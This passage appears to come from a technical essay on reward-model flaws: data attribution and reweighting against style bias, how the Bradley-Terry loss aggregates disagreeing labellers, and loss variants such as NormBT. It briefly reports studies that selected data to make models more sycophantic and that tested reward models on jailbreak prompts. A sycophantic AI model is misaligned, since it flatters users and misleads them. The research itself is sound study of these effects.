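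High scores are best used to choose an experiment. The developer can retrain without the highest-scoring pairs, then compare the result with retraining without an equal number of random pairs that have the same mix of longer and shorter winners. If the flaw shrinks more in the first case, the highest-scoring pairs contribute to it under this loss and this base model. Repeating the comparison with a different loss would show whether those pairs still matter there. If the developer repeats it with another base model, the same pairs might not score highest, a question Wang and colleagues studied with a related measure called susceptibilities.

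## Do the blamed examples stay the same when the model changes?

If a flaw comes from the preference data alone, a change to the data that fixes one reward model should also fix others trained on the same pairs. One such change is to reweight the pairs, so that some count more in the training loss and others count less. In the ten-pair example, counting each of the seven pairs where the longer response won as 3/7 of a pair balances them against the other three, and the weight on length falls from 0.85 to zero. This works for any model that can detect only length.

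The same reweighting may not work for a model that detects something else. Suppose one answer in each pair has bullet points, and the bulleted answer also won seven times, in five of the seven pairs that the longer answer won and two of the other three. A model that can detect only bullet points will put a weight of 0.85 on them. After the reweighting, bulleted answers have 5 × 3/7 + 2 = 4.14 wins and 2 × 3/7 + 1 = 1.86 losses, so the weight on bullet points falls only to ln(4.14/1.86), or 0.80. Both biases come entirely from the same ten pairs, but they depend on different pairs among the ten. If a benchmark's wrong answers were both long and bulleted, the two models would seem to have the same flaw.

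Wang and colleagues tried this kind of test on style bias. They used a reward model built on Gemma 2 9B to compute a weight for each of 74,508 preference pairs, then trained reward models from three other base models on the same weighted pairs.

### How a susceptibility is calculated

Wang and colleagues use patterning, a method that had previously worked only on small networks and artificial tasks, in *Patterning* (2026). It starts by measuring how each training pair affects performance on RM-Bench, the benchmark that sets style against correctness. To measure this, they sample many slightly different networks around the trained one, whereas influence functions use curvature. They repeatedly take a training step, add random noise, and pull the weights back towards their starting point, so that the samples stay close to the trained model and still fit the training data well.

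For each sampled network, they record the loss on every training pair and on each split of RM-Bench. The susceptibility of a split to a pair is

susceptibility = −covariance(loss on the split, loss on the pair − average training loss)

The formula works because giving a pair more weight raises the probability of networks that fit it well. If those networks also tend to do well on the Hard split, the expected Hard loss falls. Suppose there are only two sampled networks, equally probable and with the same average training loss. One has a loss of 0.5 on the pair and 0.9 on Hard, and the other has 0.7 on both. The covariance is −0.01, so the susceptibility is +0.01, and more weight on this pair would raise the expected Hard loss.

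Wang and colleagues next ran the calculation backwards, from a desired change in the benchmark losses to a weight for each pair. They asked for a higher loss on Easy and lower losses on Normal and Hard, in the proportions 2, −1 and −2. They wanted the loss on Easy to rise because a model that favours elaborate answers does better there than it should.

Countless reweightings would produce the same predicted change, so they chose the one that alters the weights least, as measured by the sum of squared changes. With a single split, the solution would be

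weight of a pair = 1 + α × target × (the pair's susceptibility) / (sum of all squared susceptibilities)

where α sets the strength of the intervention. If the target is to lower the Hard loss, the pair in the example gets a weight below 1. With three splits, the formula also corrects for correlations between them. About 5% of the weights came out negative, and for those pairs Wang and colleagues swapped the chosen and rejected answers.

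### One set of weights, four base models

They then trained each reward model from the start on the reweighted pairs, using the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss and five random seeds.

| Base model | Easy minus Hard, ordinary pairs | Easy minus Hard, reweighted pairs | Gain on Hard (± standard error) | Change on RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 45.2 points | 17.0 points | +14.2 ± 1.2 | −1.4 |
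| Gemma 2 2B | 44.3 points | 10.5 points | +16.0 ± 1.0 | −3.2 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 43.4 points | 13.8 points | +13.6 ± 0.8 | −2.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39.6 points | 34.8 points | +2.8 ± 1.6 | −0.6 |

All four reward models had about the same flaw before the reweighting. The weights from Gemma 2 9B closed 62% of the gap between Easy and Hard in that model, 76% in the 2B model and 68% in the 27B model, but only 12% in Llama. Llama's gain on Hard is less than two standard errors from zero, so it could be chance. Two other sets of weights, computed for different targets, raised the score on Hard by 10.2 and 9.2 points in the 9B model, but by only 1.9 and 0.6 points in Llama.

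Even in the 9B model, the reweighting mostly removed a bias without making the model better at recognising correct answers. Accuracy on Normal, where both answers have the same style, fell by 1.5 points. Accuracy on Hard rose unevenly, by 36.0 points in chat and 13.7 in maths but only 0.3 in code, where it had started at 29%.

The weights favour pairs in which the chosen answer is shorter, but they don't depend on length alone. To check this, Wang and colleagues tried weights based only on the difference in word count. Hard accuracy rose to 72.0% and Easy accuracy fell to 46.3%, so the resulting model was biased towards short answers. RewardBench 2 accuracy also fell by 9.4 points. They ran this only once and didn't tune the strength of the weights, so weaker weights might have done better.

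Wang and colleagues used RM-Bench both to define the target and to measure the result, so part of the improvement may be specific to that benchmark. RewardBench 2 provides a partial check because they didn't use its prompts to compute the susceptibilities. However, they did consult it when choosing the target and strength. This concern applies less to the difference between Gemma and Llama, since weights that merely suited RM-Bench's prompts should have helped Llama too.

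The other reason is that the theory covers tiny changes, whereas this reweighting was large. The changes it was meant to produce were about as big as the benchmark losses, and the weights had a standard deviation of 0.56 around an average of 0.97. Swapping the answers in a pair also isn't equivalent to giving the pair a negative weight, because swapping multiplies the pair's effect on a training step by e^gap, where the gap is the chosen answer's lead. A lead of 3 makes the effect about 20 times as strong. Wang and colleagues accept that the theory gives only the direction of the change, and that its success with reweighting this strong is an experimental finding.

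### Tracing a side effect to 2,112 pairs

The reweighting sharply lowered the 9B model's accuracy on one part of RM-Bench, from 96.3% to 52.2% on the Easy split and from 92.2% to 75.4% on Normal. This part has harmless questions that sound alarming, such as how to kill an enemy in a video game, and the correct response is to answer rather than refuse.

A proper answer is usually much longer than a refusal, so a reweighting that works against long answers might cause this. Wang and colleagues searched the training data for pairs of the same kind, using phrases such as "I cannot help" to identify refusals. They found 2,112 pairs in which the rejected answer was a refusal and the chosen answer was at least twice as long. These pairs had an average weight of 0.27, compared with 0.97 for the whole dataset. Of these pairs, 27% had negative weights, which means that training used them with their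 labels reversed.

Length accounts for about 60% of this reduction, judging by a comparison with another 10,153 pairs. In those pairs, the chosen answer was also more than twice as long as the rejected one, but the rejected answer was not a refusal, and their average weight was 0.56. Nearly all of the 2,112 pairs came from WildGuard, which includes harmless requests written to look harmful.

The low weights might still have been a symptom of the damage rather than its cause, so Wang and colleagues reset all 2,112 weights to 1, kept the other weights and trained again. The drop on the Easy split shrank from 44.1 points to 13.3, and the drop on Normal from 16.8 to 4.5, so the reset removed about two thirds of the harm on these splits. It didn't undo the debiasing, since the score on Hard rose 14.6 points overall. The drop on RewardBench 2 stayed the same.

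This is a good example of how to use data attribution. The weights supported a specific suspicion about a recognisable group of pairs, and retraining then tested it. A list of the lowest-weighted pairs might not have been enough, because the suspicion came from knowing what the damaged part of the benchmark contained. Another useful test would be to reset 2,112 other pairs with equally low weights. If most of the harm remained, that would show that the refusals mattered, and not just the number of pairs restored.

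Wang and colleagues explained a fault that the reweighting introduced. This is easier than explaining the original style bias, because they knew exactly what had changed between the two training runs and could reverse part of it.

### Do the same data matter at different sizes?

The success within the Gemma family fits earlier evidence that small and large models respond to data in similar ways. In *Small-to-Large Generalization*, Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025) trained language models with 40 to 760 million parameters on ten training sets and measured their losses on six test sets. Training sets that gave a 57-million-parameter model a low loss generally did the same for the largest model, which used 175 times as much computing power. The smallest models were less reliable predictors on two sets of factual questions, SQuAD and TriviaQA.

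Whole training sets can differ a great deal, so we can learn little from this agreement about individual examples. In a separate test with image classifiers, Khaddaj and colleagues computed attribution scores on small networks and used them to predict how the largest network would respond to different subsets of ImageNet. The linear datamodeling score, for which 1 is perfect, was 0.21 with the largest network's own attributions and 0.19 with those from networks 1,000 times smaller. The small networks' attributions worked about as well as the large network's own, but neither predicted its responses very well.

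Agreement between models can also depend on training settings. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, ranked 23 pretraining datasets by how well a small GPT-2 model did on each. At an ordinary learning rate, the ranking disagreed badly with the one from a larger, carefully tuned model of another family, Pythia. At a very small learning rate, the rank correlation rose above 0.95. They explain this with an approximation for a single training step of size η:

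change in validation loss ≈ −η × (agreement between the training and validation gradients) + η² × (a curvature term)

When η is small, the ranking of datasets depends almost entirely on the gradients. The curvature term matters more as η grows, and can reverse the order of two datasets. The rankings for different model families can therefore match for small steps but differ for large ones. The patterning weights were a large change, which may have made them harder to transfer.

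The Llama reward model's higher learning rate is unlikely to be the main reason for the weak transfer. Its rate was five times that of Gemma 2 9B, but the weights worked very well on Gemma 2 2B, whose rate was four times that of Gemma 2 9B.

### Comparing training procedures through their data

Pretraining can change which accidental patterns a model learns from the same data. Shah, Park and colleagues (2022) showed this with image classifiers in *ModelDiff*. They trained many networks on random subsets of the data to estimate how much each training image affected the prediction on each test image. For two training procedures, they listed these estimates for every test image, with one number per training image. They then removed from the first procedure's list whatever it had in common with the second's. The remainder shows which training images matter under the first procedure but not the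 second.

Test images with similar remainders often share a visible feature. Shah and colleagues guessed the feature by looking at the images, added it to random pictures, and checked whether the predictions changed under one training procedure and not the other. In a task of telling land birds from water birds, a yellow patch raised confidence in "land bird" by 12% in networks trained from scratch but lowered it by 4% in networks pretrained on ImageNet. A human face in the background raised confidence in "land bird" by 4% in the pretrained networks and lowered it by 1% in the networks trained from scratch. Both kinds of network learned from the same bird photos, so this is a real example of what happened with length and bullet points in the ten pairs.

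In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison between language models. They fine-tuned four models on the same 64,000 examples and studied abstention, which means declining to answer questions that have no reliable answer. For each model, they used influence functions to list the 1,600 examples that most encouraged abstention and the 1,600 that most discouraged it. The lists for two sizes of OLMo 2 shared 41.5% of the encouraging examples and 49.5% of the discouraging ones, compared with the 2.5% that two random lists of that size would share.

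Between 12.5% and 15.2% of the examples that discouraged abstention in Gemma 3 4B were among those that most encouraged it in the other models, at least five times the rate expected by chance. Some of the same examples therefore mattered in Gemma and the other models, but with opposite effects. A reweighting computed on one of these models could make the flaw worse in another.

Some of the information in the ranking did transfer. Luo and colleagues took the examples that OLMo 2 1B ranked highest or lowest and rewrote their answers as refusals or compliant replies. This generally changed abstention in the other three models much more than rewriting random examples did. But deleting the original examples or doubling their weight had no reliable effect, even with each model's own ranking. So when reweighting fails on a new model, the reason may be that reweighting is a weak intervention there,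 not that the ranking came from another model.

### Why did the weights barely help Llama?

Preference data may have little to do with Llama's style bias. In *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, Rosser and Lee found that removing the fine-tuning examples blamed for a behaviour was usually no better than removing random ones, with refusal as the main exception. They suspect that the base model already had many of the behaviours and that almost any fine-tuning data would bring them out. If Llama's preference for elaborate answers also came from pretraining, modest reweighting of the preference data would not remove it.

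However, changing the preference data can greatly change a Llama reward model's score. According to published results that Wang and colleagues reproduce, a Llama 3.1 8B reward model trained on the original Skywork pairs scored 49.3% on Hard, and one trained on the later collection of about 26 million pairs scored 86.5%. This shows that the base model alone doesn't determine the bias. It doesn't show that reweighting the original pairs would be enough, because the second dataset is hundreds of times larger as well as more carefully chosen.

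A more promising explanation is that Llama's bias comes from different pairs. RM-Bench changes length and formatting together, so two models can score similarly on Hard while one relies mainly on length and the other mainly on formatting. Gemma's weights correlated with length, but among pairs of similar length they had almost no correlation with bullet points, numbered lists or headings. If Llama relies more on formatting, these weights would have little effect on its bias.

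Results from SteerRM, another method, which suppresses features linked to Markdown formatting inside a finished reward model, fit this idea. Wang and colleagues quote figures showing that it raised Hard accuracy by 9.2 points in a reward model built on Llama 3.1 8B and 5.7 points in one built on Gemma 2 2B. Patterning instead helped Gemma 2B more, with a gain of 16.0 points against 2.8 for Llama. This is only suggestive, since the two reward models that SteerRM altered had different training recipes. Comparing the scores for RM-Bench's three styles would show more clearly how much each base model relies on either feature.

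Alternatively, the same pairs may be responsible in both families, but the estimates may be too specific to Gemma to identify them. With 74,508 adjustable weights and only three targets, the calculation can use any pattern in Gemma's susceptibilities, including patterns that no other family shares. Another attribution method might also have singled out different pairs on Gemma itself. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) found that different kinds of attribution method agree poorly with one another, and that this pattern is stable across models.

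The estimates aren't too specific to a single training run, though. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) argues that attribution should describe the whole range of possible training runs. Wang and colleagues sampled around only one trained network, but their weights worked on average over five new seeds and in two other sizes of Gemma. If the weights are specific to anything, it must be the Gemma family.

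Other experiments show that the effect of data only sometimes depends on the base model. Anthropic describes training "student" models on lists of numbers written by a "teacher" model that had a favourite animal. Students did not reliably pick up the preference if their base model differed from the teacher's. By contrast, *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) used one small OLMo 2 model to select 25,000 of 740,000 preference pairs for their tendency to encourage sycophancy. DPO training on those pairs made every student model tested more sycophantic than training on random pairs did. So data selected with one model can have the intended effect on others, even for a flaw that reward models share.

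It seems more likely that different pairs sustain the bias in Gemma and Llama, mainly because the weights transferred well across a thirteenfold range of sizes but badly to another family. If so, the style bias depends on which features of the data each base model picks up, and not on the data alone, even though all four reward models have it.

The most direct test would be to compute susceptibilities for Llama, which Wang and colleagues did not do. This would probably take a lot of compute, since the calculation for Gemma 2 9B took about 2,000 hours on Nvidia's B200 processors. If weights computed on Llama also failed to fix the flaw in Llama, the problem would be the method or reweighting itself. If they worked, the next step would be to compare them with Gemma's weights, first for individual pairs and then for groups such as the WildGuard refusals. Group averages should contain less noise.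 In a study of models for tabular data, *From Behavior to Provenance* (2026) found that influence estimates were somewhat more stable across seeds and checkpoints for groups of training tasks (0.91) than for single tasks (0.85). If Gemma and Llama agreed about the groups but not the individual pairs, the original estimates were probably too specific. If they also disagreed about the groups, different data would be responsible for the flaw in each model.

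A test that needs much less compute is to train Llama with the weights based only on word count. Computing these weights requires no model, so they can't be too specific to Gemma. If they shift Llama's preference towards short answers as strongly as they shifted Gemma's, then Llama's bias does respond to reweighting these pairs, and the weak transfer was due to the particular weights from Gemma.

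## Can the loss create a flaw when every label is honest?

Reweighting pairs, flipping labels and adding ties all change the data but not the Bradley-Terry loss. That loss can produce a ranking that most labellers would reject, even if every label is sincere, the data are unlimited and the network can represent any set of scores. This can happen when people disagree in ways that one score per answer can't express.

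### Three answers and two groups

Suppose a prompt has three possible answers. A contains a joke, B is plain and friendly, and C is stiff and formal. Among the labellers, 55% like jokes and rank A over B over C. The other 45% dislike jokes and rank B over C over A. Everyone labels honestly, and the three pairs appear equally often in the data.

The scores that minimise the loss are about 1.52 for B, 0.99 for A and 0 for C.

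| Comparison | Labellers who prefer the first answer | Prediction from the fitted scores |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 55% | 37% |
| A against C | 55% | 73% |
| B against C | 100% | 82% |

The reward model predicts that B beats A 63% of the time, although most people prefer A. It has a bias against jokes if we judge it against the human majority, as Bharadwaj and colleagues do in their study.

Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the odds that A beats C equal the odds that A beats B times the odds that B beats C. If A usually beats B and B always beats C, the formula implies that A always beats C, but A actually does so only 55% of the time. No three scores can fit all three results, so training produces the scores with the lowest loss. The average loss is 0.571 with the scores above and at least 0.586 with any scores that put A level with B or ahead of it. B scores higher than A because B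 always beats C, while A beats both B and C only narrowly.

### Why every flexible network gives the same ranking

For one comparison, the slope of the expected loss with respect to an answer's score is the predicted win rate minus the actual one. At the minimum, these slopes must cancel for each answer. With equally common pairs, this means that

sum of predicted win rates against all rivals = sum of actual win rates against all rivals

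For B, the predictions (0.63 + 0.82) and the actual rates (0.45 + 1.00) both add up to 1.45. The individual predictions can still be wrong when the totals match, and here each is off by 18 points.

An answer's predicted total rises with its score, so the answer with the highest actual total must also have the highest score. Ranking by total win rate is equivalent to the Borda count, a voting rule in which each voter gives a candidate one point for every candidate they rank below it. With 100 voters, B gets 145 points, A gets 110 and C gets 45.

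Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that reward models trained with the Bradley-Terry loss follow this rule in general. In *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) trace the underlying identity to Ernst Zermelo's 1929 work on ranking tournament players.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also proved that the loss is strictly convex in the score gaps, so only one set of gaps minimizes it. Any network that can give each answer its own score will therefore reach the same gaps if training finds the minimum, whether it started from Llama or Gemma. Seven base models would all prefer B to A, and their pretraining would not be the cause.

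Changing the dataset could reverse the preference. If the pairs are equally common, A comes first once the joke lovers make up more than two thirds of the labellers. An experiment like the prefix study would find agreement across base models and a reversal on new data, which would lead researchers to blame the data. But a majority needs only more than half the labellers, and the loss raised that threshold to two thirds.

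Real networks are less flexible than the proof assumes. Most answers appear in only one comparison, so the network has to generalise from similar answers, and the Borda result applies at best to kinds of answer rather than individual answers. A restricted network can do worse than the Borda count. Halpern and colleagues describe a theorem about reward models that fit only a linear layer on fixed hidden states. With a broad class of losses that includes Bradley-Terry, such a model can score one answer above another that every labeller prefers, which the Borda count never does.

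### Hidden context

Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects the labels but is not available to the reward model. In the joke example, it is the group a labeller belongs to. It could also be the instructions the labeller received or their mood at the time.

The paper illustrates the danger with a college admissions chatbot that asks users whether they want to hear about Pell Grants, which help low-income American students pay for college. Most users are well off and prefer other content, so the reward model gives lower scores to answers about the grants. This slightly helps the majority and badly hurts the students who need the money.

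They also tested hidden context on Anthropic's preference data, in which some labels are based on helpfulness and others on harmlessness. They had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the pairs by the opposite standard, because the prompts tend to reveal which standard applies. They then trained reward models from Llama 2 7B and tested them on 187 jailbreak prompts, which are designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. Each prompt came with one safe answer and one harmful one.

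| Training labels and method | Prefers the harmful answer | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only, standard | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only, standard | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both, standard | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Both, distribution of scores, average | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Both, distribution of scores, pessimistic | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The last two rows show the proposed remedy, in which the reward model predicts a range of possible scores for each answer. The range should be wide when labellers applied different standards. The average of the predicted scores favoured harmful answers slightly more often than the standard model did, so replacing the loss did not help by itself. The improvement came from ranking answers by the bottom 1% of their predicted range, which penalises answers that the two standards rate differently. The anonymous labels therefore contained some information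 about the conflict, which was lost when the model predicted only a single score.

### The other answers in the dataset

An answer's Borda count depends on which other answers it is compared with. If the dataset contained only A and B, A would rank first, winning 55% of comparisons. Adding C, which nobody prefers to B, can put B first. If A and B are equally common and C makes up a share c of the sampled answers, A's average win rate minus B's is 0.05 − 0.5c, so B leads whenever C's share exceeds 10%.

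Near-copies can change that share, and language models often produce many paraphrases of one answer. With five versions each of A and B for every C, C's share is 1/11 and A leads. With four versions each, C's share is 1/9 and B leads. Halpern and colleagues describe a modified loss that removes this sensitivity by giving less weight to answers with many close neighbours, but someone still has to decide which answers count as close.

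In *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) give an example in which raising a third answer's share from 2% to 4% reverses the order of the other two. They also looked for such reversals in 1,519 questions from Pew Research Center surveys, using the responses to estimate how much different political groups liked each option. Changing how often each option appeared in comparisons could alter the Borda ranking for 306 questions and the winner for 136. For half of those 306 questions, shifting less than 23% of the sampling probability was enough to change the ranking. These are calculations from survey answers, not tests of reward models, but they suggest that reversals like the one in the joke example aren't rare.

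### Is B the wrong winner?

Everyone ranks B first or second, while 45% of people rank A last. Halpern and colleagues note that the Borda count favours broadly accepted answers over those backed by a narrow majority. Its critics say this rewards blandness. We therefore need to say what the scores should measure before we call the ranking a flaw.

If the standard is average satisfaction, we can't answer the question from the labels. The table gives two invented sets of satisfaction levels, from 0 to 1, that produce the same rankings.

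| Answer | Case 1: joke lovers, others | Case 1: average | Case 2: joke lovers, others | Case 2: average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0, 0.0 | 0.55 | 1.0, 0.8 | 0.91 |
| B | 0.9, 1.0 | 0.95 | 0.1, 1.0 | 0.51 |
| C | 0.0, 0.5 | 0.23 | 0.0, 0.9 | 0.41 |

B is the much better choice in the first case and A in the second. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always recover the ranking by average satisfaction from such labels, no matter how many labels it has. The Borda ranking happens to be right in the first case, where a loss that followed the majority would be wrong.

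A stronger complaint about the Borda count is that voters can gain by lying. If the joke lovers, who like A best, pretend to rank A over C over B, then A wins with 110 points per 100 voters, against 100 for C and 90 for B.

Developers can also avoid the Borda count without changing the loss, by taking a majority vote on each pair and training on the result. Halpern and colleagues report that many do this. In the joke example, A would then win every comparison and come first. This method follows Copeland's voting rule, which ranks answers by how many rivals they beat. The rule ignores the size of each majority, so 51% counts as much as 100%.

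### How much satisfaction can be lost?

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the damage by a ratio called distortion. They divide the highest average satisfaction that any chatbot could have achieved by the average satisfaction that a training method delivers, and take the worst case over all possible populations. Each person's satisfaction lies between 0 and 1, and each person chooses between answers by a Bradley-Terry formula of their own:

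P(a person picks A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−k × gap in satisfaction))

The constant k measures how reliably people pick the answer they like more. If someone picks the worst possible answer over the best possible one 1% of the time, k is ln 99, or about 4.6.

Some distortion is unavoidable. Suppose 2.3% of people get a satisfaction of 1 from one special answer and 0 from all the others, while everyone else gets 0 from the special answer and 0.01 from each of the others. With k at 4.6, the labels for every pair split 50:50, even though the special answer gives 2.34 times the average satisfaction of any other. If each person labels only one pair, the labels can't show which answer is special, and no method can guarantee a distortion below 2.34.

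RLHF does worse than this minimum. If the chatbot is free to give whichever answer scores highest, the worst case for k = 4.6 is above 2.34 and at most 5.5. The worst case can be far higher when developers limit how far the chatbot may move from its starting point, as they usually do. Gölz and colleagues construct a case in which most comparisons involve an answer that the chatbot hardly ever gives. The fitted scores match those comparisons at the expense of the rare comparison between the two answers the chatbot does give, and the distortion grows exponentially with k. They do not settle what happens when the compared answers come from the chatbot itself. The worst case is also little guide to typical losses.

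Nash learning, an alternative, achieves the minimum distortion of 2.34 with the same labels. It trains a model to predict which of two answers people would prefer, without giving either a score. It then looks for a chatbot that no rival would beat more than half the time. In the joke example, that chatbot always gives answer A. So part of the distortion comes from the labels, which no method could avoid, and part comes from fitting scores with the Bradley-Terry loss.

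### Recording who gave each label

If the dataset recorded each labeller's group, a developer could use the Bradley-Terry loss to train one reward model for the joke lovers and another for everyone else, and each model would rank the answers correctly for its group. The loss therefore causes the flaw only when the data is anonymous, and by the counterfactual test the data collection is equally a cause. The developer would still have to decide how to combine the two models, which Shirali and colleagues call a social and policy question.

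They also show that less complete records can help. Linking two labels from the same person is enough to estimate how much people disagree, which allows an approximate correction. If every pair has a label from each type of person, training on only the unanimous pairs recovers the order of average satisfaction.

Their example has three equal groups of readers. One group strongly prefers long summaries, another strongly prefers short ones, and the third slightly prefers medium ones. The groups' satisfaction gaps between long and medium summaries are +3, −1 and −1, so long summaries are better on average. But medium summaries win 50.3% of ordinary comparisons against either long or short ones, so a standard reward model ranks them first. When all three groups agree, their odds multiply, and the odds of long over medium are e^(3 − 1 − 1), or 2.7 to 1. The drawback is that the groups agree on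 only about 9% of these pairs.

Shirali and colleagues tried this with reward models built on Llama 3 8B and simulated labellers who preferred long, short or medium-length texts. They drew new labels for each pair until all three types agreed, and agreement with average satisfaction rose from 89.6% to 93.9%. Collecting that many labels from real people would be expensive, but the experiment is a useful warning for anyone studying length bias, because a reward model can favour the wrong length even when nobody has mislabelled anything.

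### Cycles

In the joke example, scores that put A over B over C would match every majority, but other scores give a lower loss. Sometimes no scores can match every majority. If three equal groups rank A over B over C, B over C over A, and C over A over B, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two to one. Minimizing the Bradley-Terry loss then gives all three answers the same score, so the model predicts 50% for every pair.

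*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) proves that a set of scores can match all the majorities if and only if there is no such cycle. It also proves that with at least three labellers, a cycle becomes almost certain as the number of answers grows. The second proof assumes that labellers' rankings come from a random model in which any order is possible. Most people agree that a correct sum beats an incorrect one, so cycles are probably much more common on questions of taste than in arithmetic.

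A model that compares two answers directly can represent a cycle of preferences. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) proposes a general preference model that does this. Nash learning would give each of the three answers in the cycle a third of the time.

### Ties

The Bradley-Terry formula also has no outcome for a tie. Suppose 10% of people prefer A to B and 90% can't tell them apart. If the dataset drops the ties, A wins every remaining comparison, and the loss keeps pushing the scores apart. If the indifferent labellers pick at random instead, A wins 55% of the time, the same as in the joke example, where nobody was indifferent.

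*On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) describes two older formulas that allow for ties. Rao and Kupper's, from 1967, requires a lead of about α for a likely win:

P(A wins) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(gap − α)))

In Rao and Kupper's formula, the chance of a tie is 1 minus the two answers' chances of winning. With equal scores and α = 1, each answer wins 27% of the time and 46% of comparisons are ties. Davidson's formula, from 1970, makes the chance of a tie proportional to the geometric mean of the two chances of winning. When there is a winner, the odds between the answers are still e^gap, as in Bradley-Terry, so a gap of 1 gives odds of 2.7. The same gap gives odds of 4.2 in Rao and Kupper's formula with α = 1.

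Either formula could distinguish labellers who have no preference from labellers who disagree with each other, but only if labellers are allowed to record ties. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) reports benefits from modelling ties, but it had no human-labelled preference data that included ties.

### What more data can cure

More labels of the same kind remove random error. *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2025), the published version of their comparison of losses, proves that the score gaps predicted by a network trained with the Bradley-Terry loss approach the true gaps as data accumulate. The proof assumes that a single true score exists, that labels follow the Bradley-Terry formula, and that the score varies smoothly with the features the network sees. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that even when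 people disagree, the ranking still follows average satisfaction if people's departures from the average are independent and equally variable for every answer.

When people differ systematically, more data only make the same ranking more certain. In the joke example, B comes out ahead about 80% of the time with ten labels per pair and 99.9% of the time with a hundred. More anonymous labels on the same mix of answers won't put A first, reveal how strongly people feel or resolve a cycle. Doing any of these requires different information, such as who gave each label, or a different rule for combining the labels.

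A developer can find out which problem they have by collecting many labels on every pair among a few answers and comparing the actual win rates with the predicted ones. Random errors shrink as labels accumulate, but the 18-point errors in the joke example would remain. Ordinary preference data isn't enough for this check because each answer usually appears in only one comparison.

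## What happens when only the loss is changed?

A network flexible enough to minimise the Bradley-Terry loss ends up with the same score gaps however it is trained. But real reward models usually make only one pass through the data, so their scores also depend on how far each preference pair moved the weights during training. Xie, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *When Distance Distracts*, found that the loss causes some pairs to move the weights much further than others, even when the model is equally wrong about them.

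### How far one pair moves the weights

With the standard readout, which applies learned weights u to the last hidden state h, the chosen answer's lead is u · (h(chosen) − h(rejected)). Differentiating the Bradley-Terry loss with respect to u shows how strongly a pair pulls on the readout:

size of the gradient = (1 − p) × distance

Here p is the model's predicted probability that the chosen answer wins, so 1 − p is its prediction error. The distance is the length of h(chosen) − h(rejected).

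Suppose a model gives the chosen answer a 50% chance in each of two pairs, and the answers' hidden states are 1 apart in the first pair and 4 apart in the second. The second pair moves the readout four times as far. Each pair moves the readout in the direction of its own h(chosen) − h(rejected), so the chosen answer's score lead in that pair grows in proportion to the distance squared. The lead therefore grows 16 times as fast in the second pair.

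The formula is exact for the readout. Xie and colleagues derived only an upper bound for the rest of the network, so they also measured the gradients. Among pairs with almost the same prediction error, the gradient grew steadily with distance.

On RewardBench, the pairs that test reasoning had the smallest distances and the weakest gradients. Many of them compare correct code with a copy that contains one mistake. In one example, two programs for finding a number's largest prime factor differ by a single letter, which makes one of them check the wrong number. Safety pairs, in which one answer may refuse a request and the other comply, were much further apart.

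This could strengthen a style bias. A plain answer and one full of headings are probably far apart whatever their quality, so they would move the weights further than a pair that differs in one decisive fact. The effect would be an interaction between the loss and the base model, because the base model sets the initial distances and the loss makes larger distances produce larger updates. Xie and colleagues suggest that reward models may overemphasise superficial differences for this reason, but they did not test for length or style bias.

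### Evening out the updates

The modified loss, NormBT, multiplies each pair's Bradley-Terry loss by the average distance in recent training and divides it by the pair's own distance. The two pairs in the example would then move the readout equally far, but the lead in the more distant pair would still grow four times as fast.

Xie and colleagues trained reward models with both losses from two base models on two datasets of about 80,000 pairs each. The table gives the change in RewardBench accuracy, in percentage points, when NormBT replaced the ordinary loss.

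| Base model and data | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B, Unified-Feedback | +0.6 | −0.6 | 0.0 | +5.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, Unified-Feedback | +1.4 | −0.1 | +2.5 | +5.2 |
| Gemma 2B, Skywork | +2.5 | +0.1 | +0.1 | +3.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, Skywork | −2.2 | +0.4 | −1.1 | +7.6 |

Reasoning accuracy improved every time, as the theory predicts, while the other categories showed no clear pattern. In a repeat with five random seeds and 40,000 pairs, reasoning accuracy rose by 5.2 ± 2.1 points, and the other categories changed by about half a point or less. Poor tuning of the ordinary loss is unlikely to explain the reasoning gain, because Xie and colleagues searched for that loss's best learning rate.

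Other variants of the loss were less reliable. Label smoothing, which trains the model to be less certain of every label, lowered reasoning accuracy by 3.1 points with Gemma and raised it by 0.8 with Llama. Weighting each pair by the difference in its human ratings raised reasoning accuracy by 2.7 points with Gemma and 1.1 with Llama.

NormBT can also amplify label noise. Two answers may have similar hidden states because neither is better, and the label for such a pair is mostly noise. Xie and colleagues left out pairs with equal ratings, so NormBT's benefit may depend on how they filtered the data.

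### A penalty on the average score

Distances also change during training. Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025) noticed in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment* that the length of u stays close to its starting value of 1. The Bradley-Terry loss keeps falling as the lead grows, and since u barely lengthens, training increases the lead mostly by pushing the hidden states apart, some pairs much further than others. They argue that this uneven growth makes reward models overfit.

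Their remedy, batch-wise sum-to-zero regularisation (BSR), keeps the Bradley-Terry loss and adds a penalty:

penalty = λ × (average of all scores in the batch)²

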